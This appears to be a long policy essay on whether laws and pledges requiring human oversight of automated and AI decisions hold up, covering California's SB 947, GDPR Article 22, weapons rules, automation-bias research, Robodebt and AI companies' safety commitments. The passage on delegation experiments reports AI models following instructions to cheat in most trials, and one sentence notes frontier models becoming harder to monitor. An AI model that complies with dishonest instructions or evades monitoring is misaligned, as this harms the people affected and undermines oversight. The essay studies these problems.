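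Under *SB 947* (full text at GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision. If the worker asks, the employer must describe the data about her that the system used.

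Legislators did not define "solely" or "primarily". An employer that calls the score one factor among several will say that it owes the worker no review or notice. The burden of proof limits this tactic. Once the authorities have shown that an employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the sentence that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed "deactivation" from other provisions late in the process, so this mention is probably a leftover. An employer's lawyer could still argue that the burden does not shift in a dismissal case.

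The law is also vague about what the reviewer must do. He may rely on personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence, but also on the data that went into the system. One clause requires him to corroborate "the decision" and another "the ADS output", meaning the score or recommendation from the automated decision system. Confirming that the worker deserves to lose her job would take far longer than confirming that a score matches the log, which takes a minute.

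SB 947 is weaker than its supporters first wanted. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, partly because it required employers to notify workers before using such systems. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) reported in February that the new bill required notice only afterwards, but would also ban systems that try to predict employees' behaviour. The final version bans predictions only where the employer uses them to punish someone for exercising legal rights. Legislators also removed workers' right to sue for violations and required employers to give them a description of their data instead of a copy of the last 12 months of it. An earlier draft required the state's Labor Commissioner to enforce the law, but the final version only allows it. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers in other ways, and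 some aviation, space and defence work under federal rules or contracts is exempt.

### A dismissal that software recommends

Suppose a warehouse uses software to record how many parcels each packer scans. The software recommends dismissing Ana, a packer who has averaged 82 an hour against a target of 100. Her manager approved all 40 dismissals it recommended in the past year, and he approves hers after looking at the screen for half a minute. He doesn't know that her scanner kept failing, because the software doesn't record faults.

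In a 2018 letter, Amazon's lawyer told American labour officials that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors" (SmarterArticles, 2026, *No Robo Bosses Act*). Amazon later denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and pointed out that supervisors could override the system.

If Ana works in the EU, the first dispute is over the word "solely", since a dismissal clearly has legal effects. Her employer will say that a manager approved the dismissal. Her lawyer will reply that approving 40 recommendations out of 40, at half a minute each, is the kind of symbolic review that the Amsterdam judges refused to accept from Uber. The lawyer could also argue that, under SCHUFA, the recommendation was itself the decision because the manager drew strongly on it. That argument is less certain, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations and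 the CJEU worried that neither could explain the result. Ana's employer both runs the software and dismisses the workers, so that problem is smaller in her case.

If the decision was solely automated, the employer needs one of Article 22's exceptions. It can hardly claim that automation was necessary for Ana's employment contract, since managers have long dismissed people without software. Consent is little help either, because an employee who fears for her job is rarely free to refuse. The employer would probably lose. If the manager had spoken to Ana and checked her scanner, Article 22 would not apply, and she would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

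If Ana works in California after 1 July 2027, the manager's approval gives her employer a good argument that it did not rely "solely" on the software. But the employer almost certainly relied "primarily" on the software, so somebody had to corroborate the decision. The manager could open the scanning log, see the figure of 82 and say he had corroborated the decision. If he knew the scanner was broken, he would have to treat the figure as misleading and disregard it, but the law does not clearly require him to ask whether the scanner worked. Ana would receive a notice. She could request a description of her data and complain to the Labor Commissioner, but she could not sue under SB 947 herself.

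The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a proper review takes two hours and costs $80, and that the authorities catch one careless review in twenty. The expected penalty for a careless review is then $25, so an employer saves money by not really carrying out the review. In a lawsuit the state may also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could change the calculation for a large employer with thousands of violations.

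In Britain, data protection law would let the employer fully automate the dismissal, provided that Ana was told about it and could get a human to reconsider. Unfair dismissal law would still apply, and it might matter more for her.

### Washington against the states

A federal law could override SB 947 before it applies to any employer. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to attach a similar override to the annual defence bill.

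In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute is invalid. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework that would override many state AI laws. Congress has not yet passed one, and California enacted SB 947 six months after the request.

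Supporters of an override fairly argue that a company selling the same software everywhere may have to satisfy fifty legislatures. A national law with its own rule on human review could address that concern and protect workers in every state. The 2025 proposal would have suspended state laws without replacing them. It would have barred states from limiting AI for ten years, a kind of precommitment in the opposite direction, just when they were likely to learn most about what AI does.

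### Human judgment over weapons

Military rules use looser words. The main American one, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack, though it is often read that way. A commander who sends a drone to spend an hour destroying any tank it finds in a certain area has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though software will choose the targets. The appropriate level of judgment may also vary with the weapon and the battle.

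The directive's procedural requirements are more substantial. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base, because nobody could approve each shot in time. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when officials would be most tempted to skip it.

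Nobody outside the Defense Department enforces its directive on autonomous weapons. A defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote, although a law passed in 2023 requires the department to tell Congress about any change within 30 days. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because it resisted contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons, a limit the department would not have controlled.

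In the defence act that President Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle covers only the steps after the president has decided. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon had gone further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well. If AI systems detected an attack, classified it as real and recommended a response, a president with ten minutes to choose might simply agree. The statute's principle would still be met as long as officers carried out the order by hand.

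The provision is also only a statement of policy. It carries no penalty, and nobody could easily take a breach to court. A bill introduced in 2023, which did not pass, would have barred the government from spending money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control. Control of funds is one of the few powers Congress has over the armed forces.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their promise is broader than the American statute because it covers the decision itself. But it was only a sentence in the two governments' accounts of a meeting, with no definition of control, no inspections and no procedure for complaints. Biden left office two months later. Inspectors would have trouble verifying such a promise anyway, because they would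 need to see the software and procedures that each side most wants to hide.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could at least set common wording for conventional weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026.

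Delegations again disagreed about wording. At a meeting early in the year, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow either "meaningful human control" or, in a rival formula, context-dependent human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Others complained that the draft had dropped agreed language about weapons being predictable, traceable and reliable. The group still adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair told delegates in a session transcribed by the United Nations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that campaigners were already criticising leading countries for delaying. More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

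At UN talks on killer robots in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. After a week of talks, the conference agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and the final text left open whether any future rules would be binding (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws thought the outcome "could have been much worse", and the meeting's Swiss chair called it a significant achievement.

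Consensus means that any of the 128 members can block a rule, including those that most want the weapons. Chronicle.lu reports that some observers and former military officials would consider a process outside the convention. The governments that banned anti-personnel mines went outside it in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention disappointed them. They got a strong treaty quickly, but without the major military powers. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably bind few of the countries that lead in building them. But it could settle what "meaningful human control" means, and it might make the weapons harder to defend politically in countries that had not signed.

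### Which rules have met a real test

| Rule | Decision covered | Key words | Main exceptions | Enforcer | Later weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | "solely" | Contract, law, consent | Data protection authorities, courts | Proposed in 2025, not adopted so far |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The same | "meaningful human involvement" | Few needed, since most automation is lawful with safeguards | Information regulator, courts | Replaced the stricter Article 22 |
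| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses | "effectively" oversee | Systems already in use, for the most part | National authorities | Delayed 12 to 16 months |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | "solely", "primarily" | Union waivers, some federal work | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | Cut before passage; not yet in effect |
| Directive 3000.09 | Use of force | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Some defensive systems, urgent need | The department itself | Secretary can rewrite it |
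| US nuclear policy statement | Carrying out a president's nuclear order | "positive human actions" | None stated | Nobody | Narrower than the 2022 policy |
| Biden–Xi statement | Use of nuclear weapons | "human control" | None stated | Nobody | None announced |

A commitment can be said to have held only if powerful people wanted to break it and had some way to try. Article 22 is the only rule in the table with such a record, and the record is mixed. The rule has done well in court. SCHUFA and Uber each had money at stake and a plausible reading of the text that would have exempted them, and the judges rejected both readings. But these cases tested the rule against companies, and no government was trying to get rid of it.

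Britain and the EU started with the same wording of Article 22, and both saw an attempt to relax it in the name of growth. The British government needed only an ordinary majority in Parliament, and the article lasted about four years after the task force first proposed deleting it. In the EU, the Commission must persuade both the member states and the European Parliament, and the member states' first draft already left out its proposed change. These are only two cases, and British ministers may also have cared more about the issue. But the comparison fits the older evidence that a rule's wording matters less than whether the people tempted to relax it face an obstacle they don't control. While Britain was a member of the EU, its government could not have rewritten Article 22 alone.

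Article 14 of the AI Act has already failed a milder test. Legislators postponed it before it applied to anyone, when keeping the original date would have been burdensome. They kept the duty, so the next test comes in late 2027, when companies may again be unready. SB 947 cannot be tested before July 2027, and even then early problems may be hard to detect. If employers stop admitting that they rely "primarily" on software, workers will receive no notices, and few will know they have anything to complain about.

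The military rules are untested as far as the public can tell. No government has admitted to giving software control over a nuclear launch, but this is little evidence that the rules work, because leaders have had their own strong reasons to keep the decision. Those reasons would weaken if a government came to believe that an enemy could kill its commanders before they could respond. The Soviet Union feared this in the 1980s and built a system that could pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. As far as outsiders know, the system left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

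## Whether a required human decision stays a human decision

A rule requiring human sign-off can stay in force unchanged after the people who sign off have stopped deciding anything. Leaving the last step to a few officers in a bunker is a safeguard only if they would sometimes refuse to take it. The same is true of requiring a caseworker to approve the denial of a benefit, or a manager to confirm a dismissal.

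Suppose a benefits office gives each caseworker 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or 90 seconds per file. The software has already filled in "refuse", so agreeing takes one click. To disagree, he must write down his reasons and find a supervisor to approve them, which takes ten minutes. Disagreeing with 15 files uses up a third of his day and leaves him about a minute for each of the others. If he wrongly overrules the software, his name and reasons are in the file, whereas if he wrongly agrees, he has followed the procedure. Nobody has told him to agree every time, and he may sincerely believe that he is checking the software's decisions.

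Some agencies make it harder for staff to disagree with software than to agree with it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions a requirement that staff give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval whenever they override the software. The intention is reasonable, since the requirement should discourage careless or prejudiced overrides, but staff don't have to give reasons for agreeing.

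The file may also leave the caseworker little to judge. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a company executive, argues that software has done much of the choosing before anyone clicks "approve" if it ranks the options, summarises the evidence and sets the default. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, says people often wrongly assume that reviewers have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system.

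### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He found the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles, and ten concern a few controversial American risk scores. The proportions are therefore a poor guide to laws worldwide, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

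He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake, overriding scores that recommended release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers doesn't solve the problem, and in some experiments it made them trust wrong advice more.

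Green thinks a check that doesn't work is worse than none, because it leads people to accept faulty tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, so the court should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to change one.

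Human oversight can also let the people who buy an AI system and keep using it blame its mistakes on the people who were supposed to catch them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

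These examples show that officials use human oversight to defend doubtful tools. They don't show how many of these tools governments would have rejected without that defence, and some agencies would probably have bought them anyway. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. The agency would then at least have to give evidence that its proposed human review works.

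### How often reviewers catch a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. A reviewer may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, which helps explain why experiments have produced conflicting results.

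Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections, much as the caseworker might to avoid his paperwork. Their overall accuracy was no lower, though, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

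In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of the participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that explained its answers and was set to give the wrong one about half the time. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. When it was set to be wrong, participants with access to it solved 32% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who had no AI. Access also made people more confident.

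Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A deployed product would probably make fewer errors, but might earn more trust. NEJM Clinician summarises another trial, in which 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those whose chatbot gave flawed advice still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose chatbot made no errors.

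*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assisted assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment 38 times, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to correct a mistake 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the 80% in the puzzle experiment. The experts had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have helped them resist it.

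Reviewers may also fail to correct a system whose bias they know about. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI that ignored applicants' gender and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

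### When a careful reviewer makes things worse

Reviewers also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. This mistake does more harm as systems improve, because more of their advice is correct.

Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer rejects a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its correct ones. If every rejected wrong answer is replaced by a right one, review reduces the number of errors only when:

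e > f / (c + f)

Shaw and Nave measured both rates in another experiment with 450 people. Ordinary participants rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 12.4% of the correct ones. Others earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 decisions.

| Errors made by the system alone | Errors left after ordinary review | Errors left after review with pay and feedback |
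|---|---|---|
| 50 | 158 | 103 |
| 300 | 327 | 228 |

Ordinary review would help only if the system were wrong more than 38% of the time, and review with pay and feedback only if it were wrong more than about 16% of the time. These figures come from volunteers solving trick puzzles, and a trained caseworker should do better. A caseworker who rejected only 1% of correct recommendations and caught half of the wrong ones would improve any system that erred more than about 2% of the time. To improve a system that erred less often, a reviewer who caught the same share of errors would have to reject even fewer correct recommendations.

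A society might accept some extra errors to keep people in charge, as Amodei has said of cases where people make worse decisions than AI. But a caseworker who approves every AI recommendation makes no more errors than the AI would alone, even though no person is really deciding. A low error rate therefore can't show that a sign-off rule is working.

### Why people may want to hand a decision over

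Reviewers may defer because checking is tiring, but delegation can also relieve people of responsibility. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with die rolls. Participants watched ten rolls and, for each one, earned the number they reported in cents. They could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

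About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", and to about 50% when they chose the examples it would learn from. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial made it easy to be a little dishonest, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. Still, the less precisely people had to spell out the cheating, the more of them asked for it. Similarly, a minister who tells a benefits system to recover as much money as possible may never have to tell anyone to pursue people who owe nothing.

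In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues passed written instructions to human and AI agents. When told to cheat fully, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing lost them money. The AI models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But an office that replaces its staff with software loses any refusals the staff would have made. However, after trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

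In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let participants divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in the decision, although it made the experiment much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than those who didn't. Because participants chose whether to involve the AI, the comparison can't prove that it made them give less. But generous types were more likely to involve it than selfish types, which makes it harder to argue that the AI just attracted selfish people. Participants who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it.

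Secrecy may make delegation easier. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed over about 41% of their decisions on average when the other person couldn't tell whether they had. This did not reduce payoffs, so hidden delegation isn't always harmful, but it makes it hard for anyone outside an office to know who decided.

A sign-off rule can therefore suit everyone involved, because the reviewer can tell himself that the software made the decision while the head of the agency tells the public that a person made it.

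### Losing the ability to disagree

A reviewer can correct a system only while he knows how to do the work himself. Researchers who model dependence on AI assume that skill fades without practice, and a 2025 study of colonoscopies seemed to show this happening within months. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 endoscopists in Poland who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those done before their clinics introduced AI to help detect growths, and in 22.4% of those done afterwards.

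*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the study compared periods before and after the change without assigning anyone at random. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If doctors used the AI only for patients who seemed at higher risk, the detection rate among the others would fall even if no doctor had lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance, in which 13 endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were reliably better or worse than at the start. Among the experienced doctors,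 the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Norwegian data can't rule out a small loss of skill, but a relative fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The two studies measured slightly different things, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also did not assign the phases in random order. The studies together leave it uncertain whether a few months with AI makes endoscopists worse. Neither can show what happens after ten years with AI, or to doctors who have never worked without it. Those cases matter more for a sign-off rule that is supposed to last for decades.

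### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to reclaim welfare payments, shows what can happen when an office keeps its legal duties but stops doing the work they require. Officials could legally demand money only if the evidence showed that someone had been overpaid, and the person could correct the record or appeal. Before the scheme, officials had long used tax office data to find suspicious cases, which they then investigated, often by asking employers for payroll records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year this way.

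The new system took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported none. She had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't, the system could calculate a debt from the average without any official investigating. At its busiest, the scheme produced about as many letters in a week as the number of cases officials had previously handled in a year.

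Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those rulings, which stayed unpublished, and it kept using averaging for everyone else. A Federal Court case ended the practice. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student, had no valid basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

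The requirement for evidence eroded in practice, although Parliament had never repealed it. The software was very simple, and an AI that made more plausible mistakes might have taken longer to expose.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials manually checked the riskiest. Formally, the software only chose which cases to examine. But the officials couldn't see why it had given a family a high score, so they couldn't test the reasons for it. For years, one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

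The official also had little room to be lenient. The tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing, so parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could lose a whole year's benefit. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament fought this for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of one group of families, but the wider practice continued. The court changed its reading of the law in October 2019, and the authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

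The software was only partly to blame. Human fraud teams had targeted many of the families by investigating whole childcare agencies, and judges had approved the harsh repayments. A better risk score would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule. But officials were supposed to protect families from the software's mistakes by checking cases manually, and they had neither the information nor the freedom to do so.

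In both countries, people harmed by the system complained early, and agencies treated each complaint as an individual case. Change came only when a court or parliament could force the agency to answer for the whole practice. A right to ask for human review, like the one British law now relies on, would probably have led to more individual corrections without stopping either scheme.

### When review can work

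None of this proves that human review has to fail. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their real work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The radiologists and physicians who followed wrong advice show that expertise alone is not a reliable safeguard, but a caseworker who knows the subject and cares about the outcome should do better than someone paid a few dollars to solve puzzles online.

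Giving reviewers more time, the usual remedy, is necessary if they have 90 seconds, but it may not be enough. In Shaw and Nave's study, people limited to 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as people with no limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts switch to wrong answers more often, although it seemed to make their mistakes larger.

How reviewers use the time probably matters more. They need evidence from outside the system, such as payroll records in the Australian cases or a conversation with the worker whose scanner was broken. If the same AI writes the summary and the recommendation, reading the summary more slowly won't reveal what it left out. Green, who is otherwise sceptical, cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. In *How AI systems are becoming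 harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which makes outside evidence more valuable.

Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. Pay and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, though people still followed most of those answers. A caseworker usually hears about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals, and perhaps not even then.

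An office can test whether its caseworkers are paying attention by adding files with known mistakes and counting how many they catch, along with how many sound recommendations they reject. Airports already do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff checking luggage. This is a better method than looking only at how often caseworkers reject the software's recommendations. If they reject 2%, the software may be excellent or they may not be checking carefully. Setting a minimum rate would only encourage them to reject recommendations at random.

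Planted errors work only if somebody knows the right answer. That can be known for a benefit calculation or a scan that a biopsy later confirmed, but it is harder to know for a prison sentence or a job application. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a related point about the law, which is that showing that software biased a reviewer's decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a partial answer. In its example of software that scores job interviews, the employer first writes down the risks and the outcomes that matter, including how well the people it hires later perform. The employer still wouldn't learn how the rejected applicants would have performed.

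Good review also takes time. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the caseworker can review 30 files a day instead of 300, and most of the savings from the software disappear. The office could properly check a random tenth of the files in the same working hours. It would learn far more about the software's mistakes than it does from having the caseworker click through all 300, but it would have to admit that the software decides the other nine tenths.

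## Promises made by AI companies

AI companies have published more promises about how their systems will be used than most of the agencies that buy them. A company can adopt or drop a limit without asking a parliament. Several of these promises are now old enough to have come under the pressure that the companies expected.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest the next year, some resigned, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

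Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it no longer rules out any application by name. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supports national security, among other aims.

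Their reason was rivalry, and they did not argue that AI weapons had become more reliable since 2018 or that the original worry had been mistaken. Google's staff, who could enforce the pledge, had also lost influence. They had made the drone contract too troublesome to keep, but in April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Customers and shareholders had never shown much interest in enforcing the pledge.

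### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric of the promises to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

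A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. The company may still guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. The scores therefore measure openness as much as conduct, and outsiders cannot separate the two. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they keep each promise, in a way others can verify. Without such disclosure, outsiders would probably learn of a broken promise to protect model weights only after a theft.

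### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before building or releasing models that had them. If its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

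Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions. Eight versions took effect between September 2023 and May 2026, half of them in the last three months of that period. The table shows the changes that matter most here.

| Version | Change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three | It had missed a deadline by three days, and rushed tests were worse |
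| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | None in the log, which calls the change minor |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No duty to pause; new safety roadmaps and risk reports | Competition and a lack of regulation |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Outside trustees may request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the log |

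Some of these changes made the policy stricter, but two of the others came shortly before the old wording would have become inconvenient. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that security standard. On 10 February 2026 the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It published version 3.0 two weeks later. This timing does not prove a motive, because a complete rewrite takes months and crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks, not an immediate pause. But it is what one would expect of a promise that was easier to keep while the dangerous models were hypothetical.

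Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the absence of effective regulation. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the company's further argument that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The less careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its influence over them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would consider a delay only if its own leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

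People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. It had always kept the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Anthropic could have invoked this escape clause in a particular case and explained why, but it removed the duty instead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider this a broken commitment, and that some now think such promises from any AI company are worthless. These outsiders had some reason to read the promise as unconditional, because the summary at the front of the policy did not mention rivals.

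OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust the requirements of its safety framework if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company's restraint now depends partly on what the others do, as in the model of two racing teams, so one careless competitor could give all of them a reason to relax their requirements.

### A private limit against the Pentagon

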